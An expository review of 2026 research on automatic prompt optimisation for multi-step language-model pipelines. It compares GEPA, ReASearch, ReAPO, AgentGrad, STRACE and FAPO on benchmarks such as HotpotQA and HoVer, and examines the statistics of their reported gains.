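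GEPA also had more information than MIPROv2, which gets only scores. On the multi-hop tasks, GEPA's feedback lists the missing articles after each search. Agrawal and colleagues gave TextGrad the same metric and feedback, but the software they ran it in couldn't direct separate feedback to each module. HotpotQA lists the articles that each question needs, but a company building its own agent usually has no such list, so it would have to write less specific feedback and might see smaller gains.

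GRPO won one comparison, on AIME with Qwen3 8B, where it reached 38.00%, against 32.00% for GEPA and 27.33% for the seed prompt. MIPROv2 scored 20.00%, below the seed prompt. A plausible reason for GRPO's win is that better instructions give little help to a small model that can't do the algebra, while training can improve its algebra. The AIME dataset is also small, with 45 training problems, 45 validation problems and 30 test problems, each of which the model attempts five times.

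### Merging two candidates

Pareto selection can leave a pool in which different candidates have improved different modules. GEPA's optional *merge* step combines them. Suppose that, starting from the same seed, candidate D has a better query writer and candidate E has a better answer module. Merging goes through the modules one by one:

- If only one of the two has changed a module since their common ancestor, the merged candidate takes the changed prompt.
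- If both have changed it in different ways, the merged candidate takes the version from the parent with the higher score.
- If the two versions are identical, either will do.

The result combines D's query writer with E's answer module and requires no call to the reflection model. GEPA attempts this merge only when neither candidate descends from the other, their common ancestor doesn't outscore either, and at least one module has changed in one candidate but not the other. It allowed at most five merges per search.

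Merging raised the six-task average by 1.14 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered it by 2.45 points with Qwen3 8B. The worst drop was on IFBench with Qwen3 8B, where the score fell from 38.61% to 28.23%, below the seed prompts' 36.90%. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the losses to the merge schedule, since they had used the same settings for both models, and left the timing of merges to later work.

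Zhao, Yang and colleagues took up that question in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (October 2026). They used the same two models and kept HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench, adding two more multi-hop datasets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They tested allowing merges immediately, after three rounds of reflection without progress, or after a third of the budget. For cases where both parents had changed the same module, they tested keeping the higher-scoring version, joining the two texts, or having a model write a combined version. This gave nine settings for each of ten pairs of model and dataset.

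In every pair, at least one merge setting beat GEPA without merging. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that merging works when the settings suit the task, but the evidence is weak. If merging made no difference and the ten scores in each pair differed only by luck, one of the nine merged versions would score highest in any given pair nine times out of ten, and in all ten pairs about a third of the time. Six different settings won at least one pair, and the winner often changed in repeat runs with Qwen3 8B.

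Zhao and colleagues ran GEPA without merging under three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a search, unrelated to seed prompts). On the noisier tasks, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the standard deviation of the test score was 4 to 5 points. Differences of that size on a single task in the selection experiment above could therefore be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain all of the 6.4-point gap between Pareto and greedy selection, because that gap is an average over four tasks.

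Three of the 90 merged searches ended at least 20 points below the version without merging. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure on IFBench to prompt bloat, where joining both parents' instructions made a prompt too long and repetitive for the small model to follow. They attribute the other two, both on 2WikiMultiHopQA, to unevenly developed parents, which left a well-developed prompt for one module alongside a nearly untouched one for another. Both explanations are plausible, but when they reran failed Qwen3 8B settings with new seeds, the results came within a few points of the baseline, so the same settings don't reliably cause the failure.

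On average, a reflective rewrite with Qwen3 8B raised the validation score about ten times as much as a merge, and with GPT-4.1 Mini the average merge lowered it slightly. Reflection gained more than merging on every dataset with both models. The gains come mostly from reflection, though merging could still help by giving later rewrites a better starting point.

When they limited the reflection model to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per rewrite, test scores with Qwen3 8B fell by 3.46 points on average across four benchmarks. They conclude that long rewrites can contain useful instructions. On IFBench the limit cut off 61 rewrites, and GEPA accepted none of them. The loss there shows the effect of truncated prompts, which may differ from that of deliberately short ones.

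A merge is hard to judge by reading it. Zhao and colleagues used 16 features of the prompts, including length, overlap with the parents and a language model's rating of their quality, to predict which merges GEPA would accept. The predictions were barely better than chance.

Validation scores aren't always a good guide either. On IFBench they had no correlation with test scores for either model, probably because the test set deliberately uses constraints absent from the training and validation data. This mismatch may also explain the collapse that Agrawal and colleagues saw there. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average, so the system that scored 28.23% on the test had the highest validation average in its pool.

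Zhao and colleagues built a cautious version of merging. It merges only after reflection has stalled and at least a quarter of the budget has been used, skips weak or unevenly developed parents, and gives priority to pairs that fail on different questions. In 29 comparisons with matching seeds, none fell more than 10 points below GEPA without merging. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average change was positive on all five datasets, between 0.2 and 3.2 points. With Qwen3 8B, it was negative on two of the five, including a loss of 4.2 points on HotpotQA. They don't recommend using it in place of GEPA without merging.

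### Optimisers that are agents

In GEPA, the reflection model writes the prompts, and ordinary code decides which candidate to rewrite, how many questions to try and when to validate. Two systems from the second half of 2026 leave most of those decisions to the reflection model. In these systems, the optimiser is an agent with tools for running the task model, viewing traces and editing prompts.

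*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes ReASearch, which has no fixed loop. The agent can draw a batch of training questions of any size, test a draft prompt on questions it picks, and write Python to analyse the results. It can also ask for a validation score, but it receives only the average, never the individual questions. When Li and colleagues let it read the validation runs on AIME, the test score fell from 52% to about 50%.

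A long search produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent also keeps a file of lessons about what worked, what didn't and what to try next. This file stays intact when the system condenses the rest of the history. Removing this memory lowered scores by 2.7 points on AIME and 5.2 on Terminal-Bench, while removing Python lowered them by 0.7 and 2.2.

In one Terminal-Bench search, the agent's third prompt scored 63.6% on validation. The fourth added three refinements and scored 3 points lower. The agent worked out that one of them, a narrower search command, had missed files that the old command found. It went back to the third prompt, added a single sentence about formatting, and got 71.2%. GEPA could also return to an earlier candidate, but only by random draw. Validation ran 22 tasks three times each, so the improvement is modest, from 42 to 47 successes out of 66.

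Li and colleagues compared the two methods using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the optimiser and the same number of task-model calls for both. They averaged the results of three searches.

| Task | Task model | Seed prompt | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.00 | 50.67 | 52.00 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.20 | 82.11 | 83.40 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 63.00 | 65.80 | 67.60 |
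| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 35.56 | 42.22 | 53.33 |

ReASearch led on all four benchmarks, but by less than 2 points on all except Terminal-Bench, where the gap was large. The HotpotQA version used is the easier one with ten paragraphs, so it doesn't test search. Terminal-Bench runs are long and the budget was 300 runs, so an agent that can check an idea with little compute before a full validation probably has more to gain there.

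ReASearch also lets the agent choose the final prompt by reasoning over the whole history, even if another prompt has a better validation score. In one AIME search, the agent submitted a new prompt that it had never validated. This prompt got 78 of 150 test answers right (52.0%), against 74 (49.3%) for the prompt with the best validation score.

In November, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) at the automation company UiPath introduced ReAPO (ReAct Agents for Prompt Optimization) in *Simplicity is Enough*. Its agent follows a written protocol. In each round it runs the pipeline on the whole training set, studies up to 15 of the worst runs, groups the errors, and traces the data from module to module to find the prompt most responsible. GEPA instead takes the next module in rotation. The ReAPO agent then rewrites the prompts and runs the training set again. If the score drops, it normally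 goes back to the previous best. It uses no candidate pool or validation set, and the final prompts are those with the highest training score.

ReAPO needs six passes over the training set to complete the starting round and five more, or 900 runs for the 150 HoVer examples. GEPA used 7,051 runs. Over the six tasks from the GEPA experiments, with GPT-4.1 Mini as both optimiser and task model, model calls cost $17.40 for ReAPO and $64.50 for GEPA.

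With GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, the confidence intervals for ReAPO and GEPA largely overlapped on five of the six tasks, and GEPA was ahead on PUPA. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, ReAPO was clearly ahead on HoVer, AIME and PUPA. For the GPT-4.1 Mini comparison, Dumitrescu and colleagues tested GEPA's published prompts five times. GEPA's intervals therefore show how much scores vary when the same prompts are retested, but not how much they would vary between searches, a difference that Zhao and colleagues found to be several points on some tasks.

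Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested both optimisers on real tool-using agents in five business tasks, with GPT-5 in both roles. ReAPO won on three (product questions, meeting scheduling and database queries). On a customer-support task, every change by either optimiser disrupted the tool calls, so both returned the original prompt. GEPA won on insurance claims, with 90.3% against ReAPO's 80.2%. UiPath sells agent products. GEPA also had to use its training examples as its validation set on these tasks, which removes its main protection against overfitting.

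ReAPO's loss on the insurance task came from keeping a single lineage of prompts. An early rewrite told the agent to answer in plain text instead of using the submission tool, so the affected runs ended without a scored answer. Every later version inherited the instruction. GEPA can continue from a candidate without the fault, which is the intended benefit of Pareto selection.

Dumitrescu and colleagues also measured how much reading the traces adds by removing ReAPO's analysis tools. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimiser, the HotpotQA score was 68.5% with all the tools. When the agent saw only the average score, it kept the original prompt, which scored 39.3%. When it saw each question's score and the evaluator's comments but no traces or questions, the score was 36.1%. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the three versions scored between 66.6% and 68.2%.

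The ReAPO paper suggests that GPT-5 has already learned what a good HotpotQA prompt looks like, since the benchmark has been public for years. On the less familiar meeting-scheduling task, GPT-5 did need the traces. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, the seed prompt scored 51.4%, full ReAPO reached 71.1%, and the version given only average scores ended at 36.1%.

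## Finding which step of a run was at fault

A reflective optimiser has to choose which module's prompt to rewrite. That choice depends on credit assignment, but the single score at the end of a run gives little indication of which module was responsible. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) consider systems in which several agents exchange messages over several rounds, and the final score is the only feedback on every agent's prompt in every round.

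In the failed run on the Buddy Hield question, the query writer's bad second query left the second summariser with no team to report, so the last module could only guess or decline to answer. These three modules all produced bad output, but only the query writer made a mistake. Someone who looked only at the last module might tell it never to decline, which would replace "I don't know" with a guess without improving the search.

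A later step can also hide an earlier fault. If the last module learned in training that Hield played for Sacramento, the run can score 1 despite the useless query.

We can call a step at fault if changing that step alone would have made the run succeed. Several steps in the same run can meet this definition. A better query would have fixed the Hield run, but so would a first summary that ended with "search next for Buddy Hield", because the query writer reads that summary. A fault can therefore be repaired at a different step from the one where it began. For prompt optimisation, where a fault can be repaired matters more than where it began, as long as the repair also works on other questions.

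GEPA rewrites the modules in rotation and doesn't try to locate the fault. Rewriting a module that wasn't at fault can still help, since a better summary can lead to a better query. An agent with a single prompt avoids the issue. *MAS-PromptBench* found that GEPA improved single agents on all five of its tasks, while the multi-agent version, which keeps the rotation, gave results ranging from large gains to severe drops. Multi-agent systems differ from single agents in many other ways, so the drops can't be clearly attributed to rotation.

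### AgentGrad: change one module and rerun

Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGrad*, locate the fault by experiment. They call the parts of a pipeline agents, but on HotpotQA and HoVer these are the same modules that GEPA optimises. Each round of AgentGrad starts like this:

1. The code runs the pipeline on the training set and collects every run that fell short of full marks.
2. It adds a hint to the last module's prompt and reruns that module on the failed runs. The hint comes from the correct answer, or from rules that the output must satisfy, along with a description of the task and of the module's role.
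3. Runs that now get full marks count as the last module's failures. For the rest, the code moves the hint to the module before, reruns the pipeline from there, and continues in this way back to the first module.
4. It sets aside the runs that no single hint repaired. They get another chance in the next round, under the updated prompts.

Going backwards saves money, because the code can reuse the stored outputs of all the modules before the one with the hint.

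Every repaired run yields two outputs from the same module on the same input, one with the hint and one without. A language model compares them and writes a comment on how the prompt should change. Another call groups similar comments and condenses each group into one general comment, from which the optimiser writes a new prompt. The optimiser keeps the new prompt, which contains no hints, only if it scores higher on the runs in its group and then on the validation set.

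Chu and colleagues compared AgentGrad with three other optimisers, using the same model to perform the tasks and optimise the prompts. The test scores below are for the two multi-hop tasks, averaged over three searches.

| Method | HotpotQA, GPT-5 Mini | HoVer, GPT-5 Mini | HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | HoVer, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 46.3 | 58.1 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
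| TextGrad | 67.9 | 63.2 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GEPA | 68.3 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 50.1 |
| AgentGrad | 73.9 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |

AgentGrad came first in all four columns, but only its lead on HotpotQA with GPT-5 Mini is clearly larger than chance would explain, at 5.6 points, or about three times its standard error. In the other three columns it beat the next-best method by 0.7 to 2.1 points, less than one standard error. It was also faster on HotpotQA with GPT-5 Mini, reaching about 70% on the validation set within 1,000 runs, while GEPA needed over 6,000 to get near that. The whole search took 109 minutes against GEPA's 346, though it cost only slightly less, at $30 against $35.

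AgentGrad's HotpotQA prompts also worked on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a different two-hop dataset. Without further optimisation, they scored 51.2%, against 44.9% for GEPA's prompts and 24.3% for the seed prompts.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, adding one part at a time. A basic version scored 67.9%. Choosing the module by intervention raised this to 69.3%, and the full method, which adds the corrected outputs and the grouping of comments, reached 73.9%. Finding the right module therefore contributed 1.4 of the 6 points on its own, a gain small enough to be chance. On PUPA, the task about protecting personal details, it contributed 3.8 of 9.4 points.

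On question-answering tasks, the intervention test can blame the wrong module, because the last module can copy the correct answer if the hint contains it. In the Hield run, a last module that receives "Sacramento Kings" in a hint will probably write "Sacramento Kings", and AgentGrad will count the run as the last module's failure even though the query was bad. Because AgentGrad starts its search at the end, it is likely to blame later modules too often. Chu and colleagues look for a module whose correction is enough to fix the run, and don't claim that it was responsible for the failure.

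For GPT-5 Mini on HotpotQA, AgentGrad rewrote the prompts of the first summariser and the last module, but left the query writer and the second summariser with their one-line seed prompts. Under its new prompt, the first summariser must name the next article to find and give at least three possible search phrases whenever the answer is missing, which leaves the query writer little to do except pick one. If bad queries were the original fault, AgentGrad fixed them by changing the prompt of the module before the query writer.

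Hints also give a rough idea of how many failures better instructions could fix. One hint in the right place repaired 67 of 76 failures on HotpotQA but only 39 of 66 on HoVer. Giving every module a hint at once repaired 70 on HotpotQA and still only 39 on HoVer. The 27 remaining HoVer failures suggest that something other than the prompts was limiting the pipeline.

### STRACE: follow the fault back through the trace

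Rerunning a pipeline from each module is practical when there are four modules, but much less so for agents that take dozens of steps. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents STRACE, which was built for long runs, where a failure may show up long after the step that caused it. In one of the paper's examples, a code interpreter crashes at step 50 because a planning module chose a wrong parameter at step 5.

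STRACE works from recorded traces and doesn't rerun anything to find the cause:

1. A language model reads the system's source code and lists the modules and the links between them. There is a data link from A to B if B uses something that A produced, and a control link if A decides whether B runs.
2. A generated script goes through all the traces. It calculates how often the whole task fails when a given module reports an error, and it records the order in which modules ran, which exposes loops and dead ends. STRACE then picks a few representative failures of each type.
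3. In each of these traces, STRACE starts where the failure shows and follows the links backwards, dropping every step that couldn't have influenced it. The model reads what remains and looks for the step that first went wrong.
4. The model turns its findings about each faulty module into general rules and adds them to that module's prompt only.

Chang and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA and two harder benchmarks. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on working websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. In VeruSAGE-Bench, a system has to complete proofs that real Rust programs are correct, which a program called Verus then checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the optimiser for every method. The task model was GPT-4o on HotpotQA and WebArena, and o4-mini on VeruSAGE-Bench.

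| Method | HotpotQA | WebArena | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 37.0 | 10.8 | 42.5 |
| TextGrad | 62.0 | 17.3 | not tested |
| GEPA | 64.4 | 16.5 | 47.2 |
| STRACE | 68.5 | 23.7 | 58.5 |

STRACE had the best score on all three, but locating the faulty module can explain little of its gain on WebArena and HotpotQA. The WebArena agent has a single prompt, so there is no module to choose. In the HotpotQA pipeline every step feeds the next, so tracing back from a wrong answer leads to every earlier step and rules out almost none of them. STRACE also rewrote all four HotpotQA prompts in the same pass.

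VeruSAGE-Bench is the strongest test of this, because its system has 16 modules whose prompts STRACE could change. One of them, a router, chooses which specialised repair module to call after each failed attempt. In one setting, STRACE examined 25 representative failures and traced 12 of them to a module upstream of the one where the error appeared. In one run, the system called the same repair module repeatedly until time ran out. The fault was an earlier decision to send the task to that module, and changing the prompt behind that decision ended the loop.

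Chang and colleagues found almost no benefit from the step that finds the cause of an error. They removed one component of the method at a time and measured success on VeruSAGE-Bench. The full method scored 56%. Without this step, it scored 54%, whether the optimiser saw the whole trace or only the module where the error appeared. The figures appear to come from 50 test tasks, which would make the difference a single task.

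When they lengthened the list of links by 10% with false ones, the success rate rose 6 points, to 62%. False links can't really have helped, so differences of that size must be within the range of chance. The drops to 48% without the list and to 46% when STRACE no longer selected representative failures are therefore only slightly more convincing. The unoptimised system also scored 48%.

Finding the cause halved the cost of a full search, to $2.96 from the $5.93 it cost when the optimiser saw whole traces. But STRACE needs access to the system's code, so it doesn't suit an agent whose inner workings are hidden.

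### FAPO: check whether a prompt can fix it

AgentGrad and STRACE both end by rewriting a prompt, but some faults have nothing to do with wording. If a claim needs four articles and the pipeline can't find the fourth in three searches, better instructions may not help. FAPO (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), developed mostly at the network company Cisco, tries to distinguish these faults from ones that a better prompt could fix. Its optimiser is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit both the prompts and the code that connects them.

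FAPO first runs the pipeline on the training questions and saves each step's inputs and outputs. A second agent then uses fixed rules and its own reading of each failure to assign it to a step. It also marks the failure as something a prompt could fix, such as an overlong answer, or as structural, such as a missing search. Claude Code proposes one change for the largest group of failures, and a third agent checks that the change stays within the permitted scope, leaks no answers and does not alter the scorer. FAPO keeps the change if the validation score improves.

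Claude Code edits prompts first, and may change settings or add steps only when prompt edits have stopped helping, the analysis traces the fault to the structure, and the user's rules allow it. It can read individual training questions but gets only average scores for the validation and test sets.

Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks and three task models, starting both from the same pipeline and prompts. GEPA's reflection model was Claude Opus 4.6, and *Fully Automated Prompt Optimization*, a Cisco Foundation AI post by the same team, gives the same model for FAPO. FAPO won 15 of the 18 comparisons and scored an average of 14.1 points higher than GEPA across all 18. These are the multi-hop results, averaged over three searches.

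| Task | Task model | Seed prompts | GEPA | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 37.1 | 67.6 | 72.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5.4 Mini | 55.6 | 56.2 | 69.6 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma 3 12B | 56.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| HoVer | GPT-4.1 Mini | 43.9 | 59.7 | 84.4 |
| HoVer | GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3 | 31.8 | 80.3 |
| HoVer | Gemma 3 12B | 24.9 | 54.0 | 86.7 |

FAPO's 14.1-point average lead over GEPA combines two very different results. On HoVer and the instruction-following task IFBench, FAPO changed the pipeline itself and led by an average of 33.8 points. On the other four benchmarks it changed only prompts, won 9 of 12 comparisons, and led by an average of about 4.3 points. The three losses were all on AIME, by margins that Kassianik and colleagues attribute to noise. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came from changes that GEPA wasn't allowed to make, and the FAPO team say the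 comparison shouldn't be read as exactly like for like.

On HoVer, the analysis traced failures to searches that found too few of the needed articles. FAPO extended the pipeline from three searches to four or five, used several queries at a time, and added a step that tries to recover missed articles from the names in the claim. This agrees with the AgentGrad experiment, where 27 of 66 HoVer failures remained despite hints to every module. But if the scorer only checks whether the right articles were found, as in GEPA's version of the task, extra searches have no downside apart from cost, though a real user might not want the longer reading list.

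The HoVer scores also varied a lot between searches, with a standard deviation of 17 points for FAPO with GPT-4.1 Mini. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this to some searches finding a structural change while others only changed prompts. That can't be the full explanation, because the unoptimised pipeline varied by 15 points with the same model. Chance alone would give about 3 points on a test set of 300 claims. The gains with GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma are still too large for this variation to explain.

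On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, the analysis led to improvements through prompt changes alone. The second agent found 13 answers that were right but too wordy, 8 cases where the model declined to answer, and 17 wrong answers. An instruction to keep answers short raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule that the model must always answer raised it to 70.3%. The analysis then classified the remaining failures as limited by retrieval, but the final version FAPO selected still had the original structure.

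Most of that gain came from fixing the form of the answer, which is the easiest fault to recognise because a reader can see it by comparing the output with the reference. The always-answer rule would not fix the bad query in the Hield run, though a guess sometimes scores. Kassianik and colleagues credit the prompt-only advantage to Claude Code's long, repeated reasoning. They didn't test FAPO without the failure analysis, so we can't tell from their results how much locating faults helped and how much a stronger optimiser did.

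Cisco's post says FAPO can also optimise agents that choose their own tool calls, and includes an example project. All the published comparisons with GEPA use pipelines.

### Whether prompts have to be tuned together

Many pipeline optimisers are built on the assumption that the prompts *interact*, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the wording of another. If so, the best query prompt for one answer prompt might be a poor choice for another, and the optimiser would have to search over combinations, as MIPRO does. *CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead first optimises a shared prompt on how the agents should work together, then a separate prompt for each agent's own task.

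The effects of improving different prompts may simply add up. For example, a better query prompt might add 20 points whichever answer prompt the pipeline uses, and a better answer prompt might add 5 points whichever query prompt it uses. An optimiser could then improve each prompt separately and combine the best versions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly in April 2026, in a separate experiment from their study of whether optimisation beats an unoptimised prompt. They built pipelines of two agents, the first passing its output to the second, and wrote ten prompts for each agent. They ran all 100 pairs of prompts on 30 questions from each of three tasks, including HotpotQA. Doing this with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite, took 18,000 runs.

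They analysed the grid with *analysis of variance*, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. Some questions are harder than others, so the calculation first subtracts each question's average score. Next it measures how much the scores vary with the first agent's prompt and how much with the second's. The interaction is what remains in the 100 pair averages once those two effects are gone. For each pair it is

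pair average − average for the first prompt − average for the second prompt + overall average.

If the effects add up exactly, the interaction is zero for every pair. In practice it never is, because an average over 30 questions is noisy. The test therefore compares the interaction with the *residual*, the variation from question to question that none of these effects explains.

For HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, the variation due to interaction was 0.18 and the residual was 8.1. These can't be compared directly, because each is a sum over a different number of independent quantities, known as degrees of freedom. The interaction has 9 × 9 = 81 and the residual has 99 × 29 = 2,871. Dividing each by its own number gives the *F ratio*:

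F = (0.18 / 81) / (8.1 / 2,871) ≈ 0.0022 / 0.0028 ≈ 0.79

Noise alone would produce an F of about 1, and a real interaction would push it higher. Noise at the level of this residual should create about 0.23 of apparent interaction, and the measured amount was 0.18. The other five combinations of task and model gave the same result. Every F was below 1, and every p-value was at least 0.52.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the best pair in the grid with the pair made by choosing the best prompt for each agent separately. The grid's best pair scored 0 to 3.3 points higher, and 3.3 points is one question in 30. This probably overstates the loss from separate tuning, since noise makes the best of 100 pairs look better than it is.

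In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues add an explanation based on instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests however people phrase them. Different wordings of the same instruction therefore lead to similar outputs, so the next agent receives much the same input whichever prompt the first agent had.

The six F values, all below 1, may be slightly too low. If there were no interaction and the noise estimate were right, F should be above 1 about half the time, and all six values would fall below 1 in only one or two of every hundred such studies. The values are probably low because the residual contains more than noise. If one prompt suits questions about films and another suits questions about sport, that difference adds to the residual and lowers F. The test could therefore miss a small interaction.

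Prompt quality is a more basic issue. In a multi-hop pipeline, a run usually succeeds only if the search finds the article and the answer has the right form, so the two success rates multiply. In a hypothetical example, a strong query prompt raises the chance of finding the article from 50% to 80%, and a strong answer prompt raises the chance of the right form from 50% to 90%.

| | Weak answer prompt | Strong answer prompt |
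|---|---|---|
| Weak query prompt | 25 | 45 |
| Strong query prompt | 40 | 72 |

The strong query prompt alone adds 15 points and the strong answer prompt alone adds 20, but together they add 47, a large interaction of 12 points. If each prompt raised its own rate only from 50% to 55%, the extra gain from combining them would be a quarter of a point, far too small to detect with 30 questions. A null result is therefore expected if the ten prompts for each agent are about equally good, and the instruction-tuning explanation implies that they often are. GEPA's rewrites may differ much more than ten versions of the same request, because they add facts and strategies that the seed prompt lacked.

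Even the large interaction in the table doesn't require joint tuning. The strong query prompt is better with either answer prompt, and the strong answer prompt is better with either query prompt, so an optimiser that improves one prompt at a time still finds the best pair. Joint tuning matters only when the ranking of one agent's prompts changes with the other agent's prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning jointly if F is above 1 and separately if it is below, a rule that therefore seems to favour joint tuning too readily. Even in a pipeline with no interaction and a well-calibrated test, F would be above 1 about half the time by chance.

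The study covers only two agents in a fixed order and two mid-tier models, and it swaps whole prompts, so smaller edits or stronger models could behave differently. Zhang and colleagues expect interactions to be more likely in several kinds of system:

- pipelines with three or more agents
- agents that share a database or a scratchpad
- agents that need their input in an exact format
- systems where a later agent's output goes back to an earlier one

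The standard HotpotQA pipeline has four modules, so it already falls outside what they tested. They suggest running the same grid on other systems, which they estimate would cost about $80 and take a day's work.

Evidence from larger pipelines is mixed. In the AgentGrad experiment, giving hints to all the modules at once repaired only 4 more of the 244 failures than giving a hint to one module at a time, which is consistent with faults that can be repaired separately. The GEPA merging experiments by Zhao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. If improvements to different modules added up, merging two candidates should have worked well, but the average merge gained little or nothing. The changes to different modules may have interacted, or some of the apparent improvements may have been lucky validation scores.

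It still matters which prompt an optimiser edits. In the additive example, which has no interaction, the query prompt was worth 20 points and the answer prompt 5, so an optimiser that edited only the answer prompt would miss most of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues also measure these separate effects, which can be real even when the interaction is not. They point out that 0.6% of the variation spread over the 9 degrees of freedom of one agent's prompts is stronger evidence of an effect than 2% spread over the interaction's 81. Which agent mattered also changed with the model, so they advise repeating the test after every model update.

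## Decomposition and retrieval in multi-hop questions

When an optimiser raises a multi-hop system's final score, the score doesn't show whether the system is finding more of the evidence or just wording its answers in a form that the scorer accepts. The standard HotpotQA pipeline runs its first search on the question itself, so decomposition consists of choosing what to search for second.

Suppose the first hop of a two-hop question succeeds 60% of the time, and the second succeeds 80% of the time when the first has. The second rate is conditional because the second query depends on what the first search found. The system then retrieves all its evidence for 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of questions. Raising the first hop to 90% brings this to 72% if the second hop's rate stays the same, while making the second hop perfect brings it to only 60%, so the weaker hop is the better one to work on. With four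 hops, each succeeding 80% of the time when the earlier ones have, the system retrieves all its evidence for only 41% of questions.

The form of the answer is another factor in the product, as in the previous section's example of a query prompt and an answer prompt.

### GEPA's prompt for the second query

The seed prompt for the query writer was one line that named only its inputs and output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini is several hundred words long. According to this prompt, the first search has already used the original question, so the new query should look for documents that search missed. The query must not paraphrase the question or repeat what the summary already covers. Instead, the module should look in the summary for a linked person, place or thing that could supply the missing fact.

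The prompt includes two cases, probably taken from training questions. In the first, the summary gives the population of a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should target the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". In the second, the first search has found a song and the question asks for its album, so the query should target the album.

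On the Buddy Hield question, these instructions should lead to a search for Hield, since the summary names him and the first search didn't return his article. The advice isn't fully general, though, because both cases move from a part to the whole that contains it, and the prompt uses the words "broader" and "higher-level", while the Hield question moves from a tournament to a person.

GEPA also rewrote two of the other three prompts. The first summariser must now name the people, places and article titles that could guide the next search, and must not answer the question. This change is best counted as part of the search step because it helps the query writer. The second summariser kept its one-line seed prompt.

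The new prompt for the last module mostly specifies the form of the answer. A question about a nickname should get only the nickname, and a yes-or-no question should get "yes" or "no". For a question about what type of company Zipcar is, the right answer is "car-sharing company", with no nationality in front. The prompt also tells the module to use its own knowledge when the summaries are incomplete or seem wrong. This can raise the score in a third way, since a model that has learned the fact in training can answer correctly even when the search fails.

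The prompts for Qwen3 8B, which came from a search with merging, follow the same pattern. They instruct the query writer to identify gaps in the first search and build its query around names in the summary. They instruct the last module to answer "Medicare" rather than "Medicare cuts", and to give only the year when the question asks for a year.

MIPROv2 produced a similar lesson about queries in the form of worked examples. In one, the question asks which division Simone Benedetti's football team plays in. The summary names the team, Virtus Entella, but not the division, and the example query asks which division Virtus Entella plays in.

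### Uneven gains

These are Agrawal and colleagues' test scores before and after GEPA without merging. IFBench, the instruction-following task, involves no search and is included for comparison.

| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gain | Qwen3 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (right answer) | 38.00 → 69.00 | +31.00 | 42.33 → 62.33 | +20.00 |
| HoVer (right articles) | 46.33 → 51.67 | +5.34 | 35.33 → 52.33 | +17.00 |
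| IFBench (constraints met) | 47.79 → 52.72 | +4.93 | 36.90 → 38.61 | +1.71 |

HoVer is a useful comparison because its score depends only on retrieval. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained almost as much on HoVer as on HotpotQA. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained 31 points on HotpotQA but only about 5 on HoVer, roughly the same as its gain on a task with no search.

Before optimisation, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 11 points higher than Qwen3 8B at finding the articles on HoVer, but 4 points lower on HotpotQA. The 4-point gap could be chance with 300 questions. Still, a model that searches better should answer more questions correctly, so GPT-4.1 Mini was probably losing points after the search.

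GEPA's results on HoVer give a rough estimate of how much of its gain on HotpotQA could come from better retrieval. GEPA multiplied GPT-4.1 Mini's HoVer score by 1.12. The same factor would have raised the model's HotpotQA score from 38 to about 42, which leaves about 27 of the 31 points gained to explain in some other way. For Qwen3 8B, the factor was 1.48 on HoVer and 1.47 on HotpotQA, so better retrieval could in principle account for the whole gain. These figures are only a guide because the tasks differ considerably. HoVer uses three searches and requires every article, while some HotpotQA questions need only one paragraph.

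The FAPO experiment from the previous section supports the estimate for GPT-4.1 Mini. In that experiment, an instruction to keep answers short raised the HotpotQA validation score by 26.5 points, to about two thirds. If nothing else changed at that step, two in five of the system's right answers had been marked wrong because of their wording.

MIPROv2's results with GPT-4.1 Mini fit this too. With changes to instructions alone, it gained nothing on HotpotQA and 5 points on HoVer. With worked examples as well, it gained 20 points on HotpotQA but only 2 on HoVer. The worked examples for the last module end in short answers such as "yes", so they show the answer format the scorer expects.

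The gains in the table may be overestimates. Zhao and colleagues ran GEPA without merging three times per task, with the same seed prompts and budgets, and got lower test scores in all four multi-hop cases. They also recorded how much each reflective rewrite changed the validation score, averaged over all their searches, including those with merging.

| Task and model | GEPA, original | GEPA, mean of three reruns | Average change per rewrite |
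|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 69.00 | 58.2 | +1.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | 62.33 | 51.9 | −0.5 |
| HoVer, GPT-4.1 Mini | 51.67 | 46.2 | +0.1 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 52.33 | 44.4 | +2.0 |

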